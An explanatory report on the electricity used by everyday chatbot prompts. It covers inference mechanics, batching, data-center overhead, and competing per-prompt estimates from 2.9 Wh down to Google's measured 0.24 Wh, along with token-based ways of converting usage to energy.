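# The environmental cost of everyday chatbot use, and whether using AI changes people's environmental attitudes

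## What happens when a chatbot answers a message, and what does it use up?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer typed messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and produces new text from them. The models behind the popular services are far too big for a phone, so they run in data centers, buildings full of servers that use electricity, give off heat and often need water for cooling. The environmental cost of using a chatbot is the electricity and water used in this process and the resulting carbon emissions. This cost has become a wide concern partly because chatbot use has grown so quickly. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky,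 2026).

People ask how much one person's ordinary chatbot use consumes, and whether that use changes how the person thinks about the environment and acts toward it. The first question starts with a single message and with inference, which means running a finished model to produce an answer. Training, the earlier stage in which a company builds the model, uses energy separately.

### From the phone to the data center

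Suppose someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" into a chatbot app. The phone sends the text over wifi or the mobile network to the company's systems, which pass it to a computer in a data center. The chatbot company may not own that computer, since AI firms often rent machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Axios' *How energy powers your AI work and fun* (2025) explains. More than one model may also handle the message. Google engineers measuring their own Gemini assistant had to count several supporting models that classify prompts, rank results and decide where each prompt should go, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

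The software then cuts the text into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or about three-quarters of a word. The egg question has 30 characters and seven words, so it comes to eight or nine tokens. The exact number depends on the model, and even a capital letter or a space before a word can change how the text is split. The software also adds a few tokens to mark who is speaking and where the message begins and ends.

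If the egg question comes late in a conversation, the model receives much more text than the question itself. A language model doesn't remember the earlier messages in a chat, so the app usually sends them again each time. For *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) took 10,000 conversations in which the user's last message was a thank-you and had small open models answer it, with the whole conversation as input. In their companion paper *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), which used such prompts, the input averaged about 1,200 tokens, even though the last message was only a thank-you.

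### Reading the input, then writing the answer

The model processes all the input tokens together in a single pass, called prefill. This happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that can do many calculations at the same time. The GPU calculates how the tokens relate to one another and keeps the results in its memory. The pass ends by producing the first token of the answer.

The model then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This stage is called decoding. For every token, the chip has to fetch the stored results from prefill and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Moving that data takes much more work than the arithmetic for one token, so the chip spends most of its time loading from memory, as Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) describe in *The Cost of Context*.

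*Small Talk, Big Impact*, by Delavande and her co-authors, reports that a GPU drew 684 watts during prefill, when it reads the conversation, and 293 watts during decoding, when it writes the reply. By the paper's timing formulas, the GPU takes about 0.4 seconds to read a 1,200-token conversation and about eight seconds to write a 300-token reply (some 225 words). Because energy is power multiplied by time, writing that reply uses roughly eight times as much energy as reading the conversation, at less than half the power.

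Ruf and Detyniecki found a wider gap per token. With efficient serving software, an output token used several hundred times as much energy as an input token. Both teams ran small models and gave the chip one request at a time, which makes decoding look less efficient than it is in a busy data center. Output tokens still use more energy there, so the length of the answer usually matters far more than the length of the question. The answer can also be longer than it looks, since some models first write reasoning tokens that the user never sees.

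As the model produces tokens, the software turns them back into text and sends them to the phone, so the reply appears a few words at a time.

### Why one chip answers many people at once

A GPU that served one person at a time would waste most of the power it draws. Part of that power is static, meaning the chip draws it whether or not it is doing useful work. Delavande and colleagues, in *Understanding Efficiency*, put this idle draw at around 120 watts for the Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU. With only one user, all of it would be attributed to that user's eight seconds of decoding.

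Servers therefore process many users' prompts together, which is called batching. This suits decoding especially well because, once the chip has loaded part of the model's weights, it can use them to compute the next token for a hundred conversations almost as easily as for one. The energy used for loading is then shared among all of them. In current systems, a new prompt joins the group when it arrives and leaves when its answer is complete, without waiting for the others. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the chip's power rises much more slowly than its output as the group grows, so the energy per token falls.

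How much batching reduces energy use depends on the model and the starting point. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches could cut energy per token three- to fivefold. *Understanding Efficiency* reports a bigger drop for one small model, which used less than a twelfth of the energy per request after the researchers switched from processing requests one at a time to a server with continuous batching. Some of that drop came from other improvements in the server software.

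Memory limits the size of a batch, because the chip has to hold stored results for every conversation in it, and long answers need more room. Chung and colleagues could fit 512 ordinary chats at a time on one newer Nvidia GPU running Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, but only 128 when the same model was reasoning through hard science problems. Larger batches also make each person wait longer between tokens, so operators have to balance speed against the cost of each answer.

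The energy a model uses per answer therefore varies. Answering the same egg question takes more energy on a half-empty server than on a full one, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can fill its servers, unlike a laboratory test with one request. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that estimates which ignore batching and other standard techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. The team works at Microsoft, which has an interest in low estimates, but the Michigan measurements are broadly consistent with its argument.

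### Where the electricity goes

Small amounts of energy are usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a thousand make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. According to Ritchie's online calculator for home energy use, *Does that use a lot of energy?*, a 10-watt LED bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes, charging a phone fully takes about 20 Wh, boiling a full kettle takes about 100 Wh, and a ten-minute electric shower takes nearly 1,600 Wh. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's use at around 29,000 Wh a day. Recent estimates put a short text prompt at well under 1 Wh.

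Google's measurements show how that small amount divides. For the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, Elsworth and colleagues attribute 58% of the electricity to the AI chips at work. Another 25% goes to the rest of the server, meaning its ordinary processor and memory, which feed the chips. Idle machines take 10%. Google keeps spare servers switched on so that a surge of prompts or a breakdown does not leave users waiting, and someone's prompts have to account for them. The last 8% is the overhead of the building: cooling, plus losses in converting and distributing power. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

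Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. To cool the hardware, modern AI data centers run liquid through metal plates set against it. The liquid absorbs the heat and transfers it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Pumps, fans and chillers run this process.

The industry measures a data center's energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The lowest possible value is 1.0. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026) gives the example of a PUE of 1.2, at which every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average of 1.09 across the company's own sites for 2025. Uptime Institute's *The growing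 PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) describes a worldwide survey that found an average of 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. New large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

Ostrovsky writes that less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the chips, while Google's share is 58%. These differences explain how both figures can be right. If Google's servers were in a building with a PUE of 1.3, the chips' share would drop to about 48%, and at 1.52 it would be about 41%. PUE also counts idle servers as computing equipment, so a data center could have an excellent PUE while many of its machines did nothing.

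### What an energy figure counts

How much the egg question used up depends on the measurement boundary, meaning what is counted. The boundary may include only the chip, or also the server, the idle machines, the cooling, or even the development of the model. Google's engineers calculated their figure in two ways to show how much this choice matters. Counting chips, servers, idle machines and cooling gave a result 2.4 times as high as counting only active chips in the company's most efficient data centers. Most of the gap came from the wider boundary, which on its own multiplies the chip figure by about 1.7. The rest came from the narrower count including only the most efficient data centers.

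In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. The estimates for a single chatbot answer differed by a factor of about 100, mostly because the studies counted different parts of the system and different units of work.

Even Google's wide boundary leaves out the phone, the internet between the phone and Google, and the training of the model. The first two are probably small. Ritchie estimates that carrying an hour of streamed video across the network adds about 0.18 Wh, and a few paragraphs of text are a tiny fraction of that data. Reading the answer for a minute uses around 0.03 Wh on a phone whose battery lasts ten hours of use. Training is a larger omission, and its energy use is harder to divide among users because it happens before anyone has sent a prompt and nobody knows how many prompts the model will eventually answer.

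Power stations that burn coal or gas emit carbon dioxide, so the emissions from a prompt depend on where the data center gets its electricity. Manufacturing the hardware adds to these emissions. Generating electricity also uses water, and many data centers evaporate water to carry heat away. Evaporation often saves power, so an operator can sometimes improve a data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) by using more water.

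### Whether using a chatbot changes the user

Whether the person who asked about the egg will think or live differently afterwards is a separate question, and it involves attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which are easy to confuse. An attitude is how someone judges a thing, in this case how much they value and support protecting the environment. An intention is a plan, such as to send fewer prompts or to fly less next year. Behaviour is what the person then does. Researchers usually learn about attitudes and intentions by asking people, while a meter or a usage log can record behaviour. Any one of these can change without the others. Someone may come to worry more about the climate and mean to cut back, but carry on as before because their job depends on the software or because the habit is strong. Someone with no interest in the climate may turn down the thermostat because their electricity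 bill has gone up. So a survey in which chatbot users express greener views cannot establish that they use less energy, and a fall in someone's prompts does not prove that their attitude has changed.

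## How much electricity does an ordinary text prompt use?

Most estimates since 2025 put an ordinary text prompt at around 0.3 Wh, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for about two minutes. Before that, journalists and researchers usually repeated an estimate of about 3 Wh. Chatbots became more efficient in the meantime, but much of the difference comes from the assumptions behind the old number, above all about the length of a typical answer.

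### Where 3 watt-hours came from

The old electricity figure began as a cost estimate. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), Patel and Ahmad of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, estimated the cost of running ChatGPT, then a few months old. They assumed 13 million daily users who each got 15 responses of 2,000 tokens, and a model with 175 billion parameters (weights). On those assumptions, OpenAI needed 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, costing $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per response. Much of this was guesswork, and they asked readers to challenge it.

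Later that year the researcher Alex de Vries used their server count in a *Joule* article, "The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence". An A100 server draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts. Running 3,617 of them at that power all day takes 564 megawatt-hours (564 million Wh), the daily total IT World Canada reported from the article. Thirteen million people getting 15 responses each makes 195 million responses, so each response comes to 2.9 Wh.

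De Vries also quoted the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that an AI-powered search would probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary one. Google had estimated in 2009 that a search took 0.3 Wh, so ten times that is 3 Wh. The two results seemed to confirm each other, although one rested on a guess about OpenAI's servers and the other on a remark about cost and a 14-year-old number. The comparison with search then spread widely. An NYU article cites the Electric Power Research Institute, an American nonprofit, for the figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, about ten times as much as a Google search.

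The calculation ran high mainly because it assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the average response was under 270 tokens. De Vries also assumed that every server drew its maximum power around the clock, even though Patel and Ahmad had assumed that the machines would be idle half the time. However, the 564 MWh covers only the servers, and including cooling would have made the result higher.

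A 2022 measurement that seemed to support the old figure came from lightly loaded machines. Researchers found that BLOOM, an open model about the size of the one Patel and Ahmad assumed, used about 4 Wh per query. Their machines received only 558 requests an hour and processed them one at a time, whereas commercial services process requests in batches.

### Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4o

In February 2025 Epoch AI redid the estimate for GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) starts from the arithmetic that a model has to do for each token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how big GPT-4o is, so Epoch AI took the high end of its own earlier estimate, 400 billion parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and Epoch AI supposed that GPT-4o used a quarter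 of them, or 100 billion. Each active parameter needs about two calculations per token. An answer of 500 tokens, roughly 400 words, therefore takes about 100 trillion calculations. The energy follows in four steps:

1. An Nvidia H100 chip can do up to 989 trillion calculations a second, so at top speed it would finish the answer in about 0.1 seconds.
2. Chips that serve a chatbot reach perhaps 10% of their top speed, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
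3. The chip draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server and the building's cooling, the total is up to about 1,500 watts.
4. On average the equipment draws about 70% of its maximum, so one second uses 1,050 watt-seconds. Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 0.29 Wh.

Because the chip processes answers in batches, that second is one person's share of its time, and the answer itself takes longer to appear.

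Three of Epoch AI's changes are enough to explain why its estimate is lower than de Vries's. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the answer, cutting 2,000 tokens to 500 lowers the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.7 Wh. Assuming the servers draw 70% of peak power instead of 100% lowers it to 0.5 Wh, and assuming 100 billion active parameters instead of 175 billion lowers it to 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI also assumes a more efficient chip, the H100 instead of the A100, which would lower the estimate further. Its other assumptions, such as an allowance for cooling, must therefore be somewhat more cautious than the old ones.

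The 10% is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI supported it with the prices that hosting companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. A company that rented H100s for $2 an hour and ran them at top speed could produce a million tokens for about 22 cents, but customers paid about $3.50 on average. Because these companies compete on price and probably make little profit, Epoch AI inferred that their chips run at a tenth of top speed or less. Chips also spend time waiting for memory during decoding, which fits with a low figure. But if the companies were making a large profit, their chips would be running faster than that and each answer would use less energy. At 30% of top speed and the same power draw, an answer would use 0.1 Wh.

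Epoch AI concluded that other reasonable assumptions about GPT-4o's size, the chips' speed and the length of the answer could put the figure between 0.1 Wh and 4 Wh. So 3 Wh is possible, but only if several pessimistic assumptions hold at once. The 0.3 Wh estimate is for a short typed question, and pasting in a long document uses far more electricity.

### Altman's number, and an estimate from response speed

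In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second. He didn't explain how the figure was calculated. Elsworth and colleagues at Google object that without a method, nobody can tell which parts of the system the figure includes or compare it with other figures. If OpenAI counted only its chips, the total would be nearly 0.6 Wh at Google's ratio, in which the whole system uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the chips alone.

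The word "average" is also unclear. It could mean total electricity divided by all queries, including long reasoning tasks, in which case a quick question would probably use less than 0.34 Wh. It could also mean a typical query, in which case the figure leaves out the demanding ones. Sasha Luccioni, then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Science News in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous answer would have to be a range: "You can't just throw a number out there."

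Researchers without access to OpenAI's machines can still time its answers. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate the energy use of 30 models. It takes benchmark data on how long each model takes to produce its first token and how many tokens per second it then produces, and uses them to calculate the time needed for a short exchange of 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens. It then multiplies that time by the power attributed to one request and by the data center's PUE.

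Jegham and colleagues could time answers from outside but couldn't measure the power, so they had to assume the hardware. For GPT-4o, they assumed a server that handles eight requests at a time on eight H100-class chips, each drawing 45% to 60% of its maximum power. One request's share is about 700 watts, so their estimate of 0.42 Wh, give or take 0.13, equals about two seconds at that power.

Jegham and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on their assumption that requests are processed in batches of eight. They chose eight because most models start to reply within a second, which earlier studies had found to be typical of batches between 4 and 16. In their formula, if speed and power stay the same, a batch of 16 halves the energy per request and a batch of 4 doubles it. Real batches may be much larger, since in Chung and colleagues' tests in Michigan, one newer chip could hold hundreds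 of ordinary chats at once with a mid-sized model.

The method has a more basic weakness, because a reply can be slow for reasons that raise energy use or reasons that lower it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, also came out at 0.42 Wh. Because it answered more slowly than GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on old A100 chips. Epoch AI mentions another possibility, which is that a company can save money by generating tokens more slowly. Processing requests in larger batches slows the replies and saves energy, but an estimate based on reply time would count the delay as extra energy.

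Their comparison between models is still informative, because errors of this kind can't easily explain some of the gaps. For the same short exchange, the estimates are 0.10 Wh for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.92 Wh for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 Wh for GPT-4.5, none of which is a reasoning model. ChatGPT may answer a question with any of several models, depending on the user's plan and settings.

The estimates of 0.3 Wh and 0.42 Wh are close to the median of 0.31 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for large models at commercial scale. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI and Jegham's team both assumed a large model on H100-class chips. Neither could check, since only the companies can measure how much electricity their systems use.

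### What Google measured

Of the three biggest developers of closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), only Google has published both a measurement of the electricity its working data centers use per prompt and its method. Its engineers found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, as much as a 100-watt television uses in about nine seconds.

Google's engineers identified the machines that ran each model behind the app. They recorded at the machines' power supplies how much electricity went to the AI chips and how much to the rest of the server. They also logged how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. They then added the data center's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts, over periods of at least a day. This meant they didn't have to guess the model size, the batch size or how busy the chips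 were. Those guesses determine the results of estimates made outside the company.

Chips account for 58% of the 0.24 Wh, or 0.14 Wh. The engineers' narrower count, which included only chips in the tenth of data centers with the lowest energy per prompt, gave 0.10 Wh. The 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh figures for Gemini can describe the same prompts.

Differences in measurement method can change the estimate several-fold. Google's engineers compared two published measurements of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. One team's result works out at about 0.28 Wh per prompt and the other's at about 1.7 Wh, six times as much. Test conditions, such as whether the chip handles one request at a time, explain gaps like this better than anything about the model does.

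Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models account for a factor of 23 and busier machines for another 1.4. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the drop partly to smaller models trained to imitate larger ones and to designs that activate only part of the model for each token.

Multiplying back gives about 8 Wh for the median Gemini prompt in May 2024. That is nearly three times de Vries's 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT, which people now often treat as an obvious exaggeration. This suggests that 3 Wh wasn't an absurd guess for a chatbot of that period, and that a correct figure can go out of date within a year. It doesn't show that de Vries was right about ChatGPT, which is a different service running on different chips.

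### What a median leaves out

Google's engineers chose the median, the middle value when all the values are in order, because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts either involve a great many tokens or go to a little-used model on underused machines. They pull the mean upward, and the mean also fluctuates from day to day. The median better describes what a typical user does.

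The median is the wrong number for working out a total, however. Suppose that 90% of prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other 10% used 5 Wh. The median would be 0.24 Wh but the mean would be about 0.72 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about two-thirds of the electricity. The 90/10 split and the 5 Wh figure are invented, because Google has published only the median. A person who mostly asks short questions can multiply their number of prompts by 0.24 Wh and get a roughly correct total, but this doesn't work for anyone who regularly gives the model long documents or hard problems.

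Google's engineers calculated the 0.24 Wh median from the average for each model rather than from individual prompts. They ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and went up the list until they had covered half of all prompts. The median is the average for the model at that point. If Google had moved many users from a large model to a small one, the median could have dropped sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. Some of the 33-fold fall may have happened this way, since the engineers list Google's smaller Flash models among the improvements.

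Google's figure covers only text, so it also leaves out pictures and video. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* points out that Google's paper doesn't precisely define a prompt. The technology site The Decoder called the comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR" because almost nobody sends only one request. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

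### Why a newer figure is twice as high

In Epoch AI's July 2026 guide, Ostrovsky put the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 Wh. This is twice the organisation's estimate from a year and a half earlier, mainly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the earlier figure left out. Ostrovsky estimates that generating a response takes about 100 trillion calculations, the same as in the 2025 estimate for GPT-4o.

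Epoch AI's 2025 article has the figures needed to check whether development could add this much. Training a model like GPT-4o used 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or nearly 50 million kWh. ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day, and GPT-4o had been available for nine months. If all those messages had gone to GPT-4o, training would have added about 0.18 Wh per message.

That figure covers only the final training run. Companies also use computing power on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release, and according to Ostrovsky, final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers used for research and development. Counting all of it for GPT-4o could have added more energy per message than the 0.3 Wh used for answering. ChatGPT now has far more users, which spreads the training energy over more messages, but the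 newest models also take much more energy to train. Any such per-message figure will change with the number of messages people send, even if the machines do the same work for each one.

Someone deciding whether to send one more message can leave out the electricity used to develop the model, because the company has already trained the model. But an estimate of how much of AI's total electricity use goes to serving chatbot users should include development.

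### The models that have no figure

Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. OpenAI's only per-prompt figure is still Altman's, and Anthropic has published none for Claude. Microsoft's researchers have estimated a range for large models in general rather than measuring the company's assistant, Copilot. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) don't include a new per-prompt figure, and according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report repeats the 33-fold fall. At the end of October, Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures of 0.24, 0.3 and 0.34 Wh for an ordinary answer.

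The makers of the strongest public models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, have released no energy figures for them. The 2025 figures are for models that most people no longer use.

Outside estimates fill part of the gap, but with a wide margin of error. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) mentions an estimate for GPT-5, made without internal data, that went as high as 40 Wh per prompt, more than a hundred times Google's median.

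The most systematic attempt so far is CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released in September 2026. Its researchers made over 2,400 test runs of more than 20 open models on known hardware, varying the chips, batch sizes and server settings. They then estimated the energy use of each closed GPT or Claude model from the power measurements of the open models that perform most like it. The *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process and adds the energy used by servers, idle capacity and cooling.

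For the same task, energy use varied by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model. Lighter models, such as Haiku from Anthropic and Terra from OpenAI, needed on average only a little over a quarter of the energy of the larger ones that the same companies offer for difficult work, Opus and Sol among them. The researchers also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Google's numbers show that efficiency has improved, but companies have also been building larger models, so readers can't simply lower a 2025 figure to account for two years of progress.

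CLEER has the same weakness as Jegham's estimates because it also infers hidden hardware from what users can observe. It also can't independently check Google's figures. Its Gemini estimates start from the chip energy that Google published, since no accessible tool can directly measure the energy Google's own chips use.

### The figures side by side

| Source | Energy per prompt | Date | Model | Method | What the figure includes |
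|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | 2.9 Wh | 2023 | ChatGPT | Estimated servers divided by estimated responses | Servers at full power all day; no cooling |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | February 2025 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | Calculation from assumed model size and chip speed | Chips, servers, cooling |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | 2025 | GPT-4o, 300-token answer | Response speed and assumed hardware | Chips, servers, cooling; no idle machines |
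| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow count | 0.10 Wh | May 2025 | Gemini app, median text prompt | Measurement in Google's most efficient data centers | Chips only |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full count | 0.24 Wh | May 2025 | Gemini app, median text prompt | Measurement across Google's data centers | Chips, servers, idle machines, cooling |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | June 2025 | ChatGPT, "average" query | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
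| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | July 2026 | A free chatbot, 100-word message | Estimate | Answering the message, plus a share of model development |

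## How well do token counts stand in for energy?

People outside the companies can't directly measure how much electricity a chatbot's servers use, so most estimates start from token counts. Companies charge software developers by the token and report how many tokens each request read and wrote. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), which deals with language models in education research, recommends adding up those tokens, guessing the size of the model and converting the result into electricity use. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) counts only output tokens and multiplies them by a fixed amount of electricity per token.

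Chatbot apps usually don't even show users the token count. *A Token-Level Framework for Quantifying ChatGPT’s Environmental Impacts*, a paper by a high school student, presents PromptFootprint, a Chrome extension that estimates tokens by multiplying the number of words on the screen by 1.3. The extension then assigns about 1.1 Wh to every thousand GPT-4o tokens, whether they are input or output.

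*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between how services bill and how chips use energy. A service bills for tokens, but a chip uses energy for as long as it is occupied with a request, and two requests with the same number of tokens can occupy it for different lengths of time. Converting a token count to energy therefore requires a rate that accounts for everything else that affects energy use.

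### The linear model

The simplest conversion has three rates:

Energy = a × input tokens + b × output tokens + c

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, used a chatbot that showed people an energy estimate for each reply, calculated as a × tokens read + b × tokens written + c. Here a is the energy needed to read one more token, b is the energy needed to write one more, and c is a fixed overhead for every request. For GPT-4o they set a at 0.00021 Wh, b at 0.00083 Wh and c at 0.02 Wh. A question of 100 tokens with an answer of 300 then comes to 0.021 + 0.249 + 0.020, or 0.29 Wh. If the same question came at the end of a conversation and the model had to read 1,200 tokens in total, the estimate for an answer of the same length would be 0.52 Wh.

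The 0.29 Wh is close to the previous section's estimates for GPT-4o because Patkar and colleagues calibrated their rates to such an estimate, so the match is not evidence that the formula works. They set b at four times a, based on benchmark reports and commercial prices. For smaller models, they scaled a and b down according to the relative amount of computation but left c, the fixed overhead, unchanged. That overhead makes up nearly four-fifths of the 0.025 Wh they estimate for the same exchange with GPT-4.1 nano.

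Other researchers use the same formula with very different rates. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) also weights output tokens three times as heavily as input tokens, but sets b at 0.45 millijoules per token. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) At that rate, a 300-token answer would use about 0.00004 Wh, thousands of times less than Google measured for its median prompt. The rate is almost certainly wrong for a commercial chatbot, but it may still be good enough for comparing prompts.

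The straight-line assumption is reasonably accurate for answers of ordinary length. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran small open models on Nvidia's H200 chip, kept the input fixed and measured the energy for answers of 10, 128 and 512 tokens. In the four cases where they report the fit, the line was within half a percent of the measured energy at 512 tokens and within 8% at 128. At 10 tokens it was off by 5% to 39%, so the formula is least reliable for very short answers.

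### Microsoft's estimate

The most careful attempt to get from tokens to watt-hours is the one by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, which the journal *Joule* published in 2026. Instead of fixing a rate per token, they calculate how long a request occupies a server:

Energy per prompt (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × (server power × tokens ÷ tokens per second) × (1 ÷ efficiency factor)

Dividing the tokens by the server's speed gives the seconds of server time the prompt uses. Multiplying that time by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and 3.6 kilojoules equal one watt-hour. Multiplying by PUE adds the building's overhead. The efficiency factor is 1 for current systems, and the team raises it to explore future improvements.

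A server with eight H100 chips draws 7.14 kilowatts at 70% of its maximum power. If it writes 2,300 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer uses 0.13 seconds of its time and 0.93 kilojoules. In a data center with a PUE of 1.2, overhead raises this to 1.12 kilojoules, or 0.31 Wh. The speed of 2,300 tokens a second is illustrative, but it lies between Nvidia's benchmark results for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (1,300) and Llama 3.1 405B (about 3,660).

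Oviedo and colleagues did not settle on one value for each input. They drew 10,000 random combinations from ranges that they considered realistic:

- Server power centers on 70% of the maximum and mostly falls between 40% and 90%.
- PUE mostly falls between 1.05 and 1.40.
- The input is always 500 tokens.
- The output varies around a median of 300 tokens, with half of all answers between 129 and 618.
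- The server's speed comes from a formula fitted to Nvidia's benchmarks, in which it depends on the model and on the length of the input and output.

For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and half the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the team raised the median answer length to 5,000 tokens to represent reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh, with half the results between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

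The answer became almost 17 times as long, but the energy rose only 13-fold. In the benchmarks, a server generates more tokens per second when answers are longer, partly because the work of reading the input is spread over more output. For very long answers, the formula holds the speed at the highest value in the benchmarks, although real servers slow down. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate for long answers too low.

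The 0.31 Wh figure also leaves out idle machines, networking and daily swings in demand. To include these in its totals, the team multiplies by 1.31. A billion ordinary prompts a day would then use 0.73 million kWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the median. Long answers raise the average, as a few heavy prompts do in Google's data. If one prompt in ten were of the 5,000-token kind, the daily total would rise to 1.7 million kWh.

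### Comparing the estimate with measurements

Oviedo and colleagues compared their estimates with measurements of open models on well-filled servers, made by Chung's group in Michigan and by Caravaca and colleagues. All but one of the measurements fell within the middle half of the estimates. But for most models the top of that range is three or four times the bottom, so falling inside it is not a demanding test.

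The measurements also count only the chips, while the estimates cover the whole server and the building. In Google's breakdown, chips, servers and cooling together use about 1.6 times as much as the chips alone. Applying that ratio gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Estimate, with middle half | Measured, chips only | Measured × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh (0.19–0.68) | 0.21 Wh in both tests | 0.33 Wh |
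| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh (0.05–0.17) | 0.04 and 0.05 Wh | 0.06 and 0.08 Wh |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 Wh (0.03–0.11) | 0.11 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

The adjustment improves the estimates for the two Llama models, but the estimate for Mixtral ends up at about a third of the measured value. Estimating energy from tokens and server speed can therefore get the order of magnitude right for a known model on known hardware, with an error of perhaps two- or threefold. For closed models like GPT or Claude, the hardware and model size are also guesses.

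### Same number of tokens, different energy

Energy per token depends most on model size. Chung and colleagues compared models from the Qwen 3 family on the same chip and the same reasoning task. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which uses 3 billion of them for any one token, needed 28% as much energy per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion. But the number of active parameters isn't enough to predict energy per token. A model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion model because it had to be spread over more chips.

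Researchers have to guess how many active parameters closed models use. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* assumes 100 billion for the strongest models, based on Qwen 3. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for AI research, recommends assuming 50 billion, based on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Both calculate energy in proportion to this number, so using 100 billion instead of 50 billion doubles the estimate for the same token counts.

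Batch size also changes the rate, and its effect depends on input length. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that answering 16 requests together instead of one cut a small Llama model's energy per output token 11-fold when each input had 512 tokens, but less than fourfold when each had 4,096. Fixed values of a and b can't represent this, because input length changes the energy used per output token.

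The chip makes a smaller difference. When Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's newer B200 with the H100 at the same response speed, the B200 used less energy in 88% of the language-model tests, with a median saving of 35%. Results in individual tests ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more, and users cannot tell which chip processed their request.

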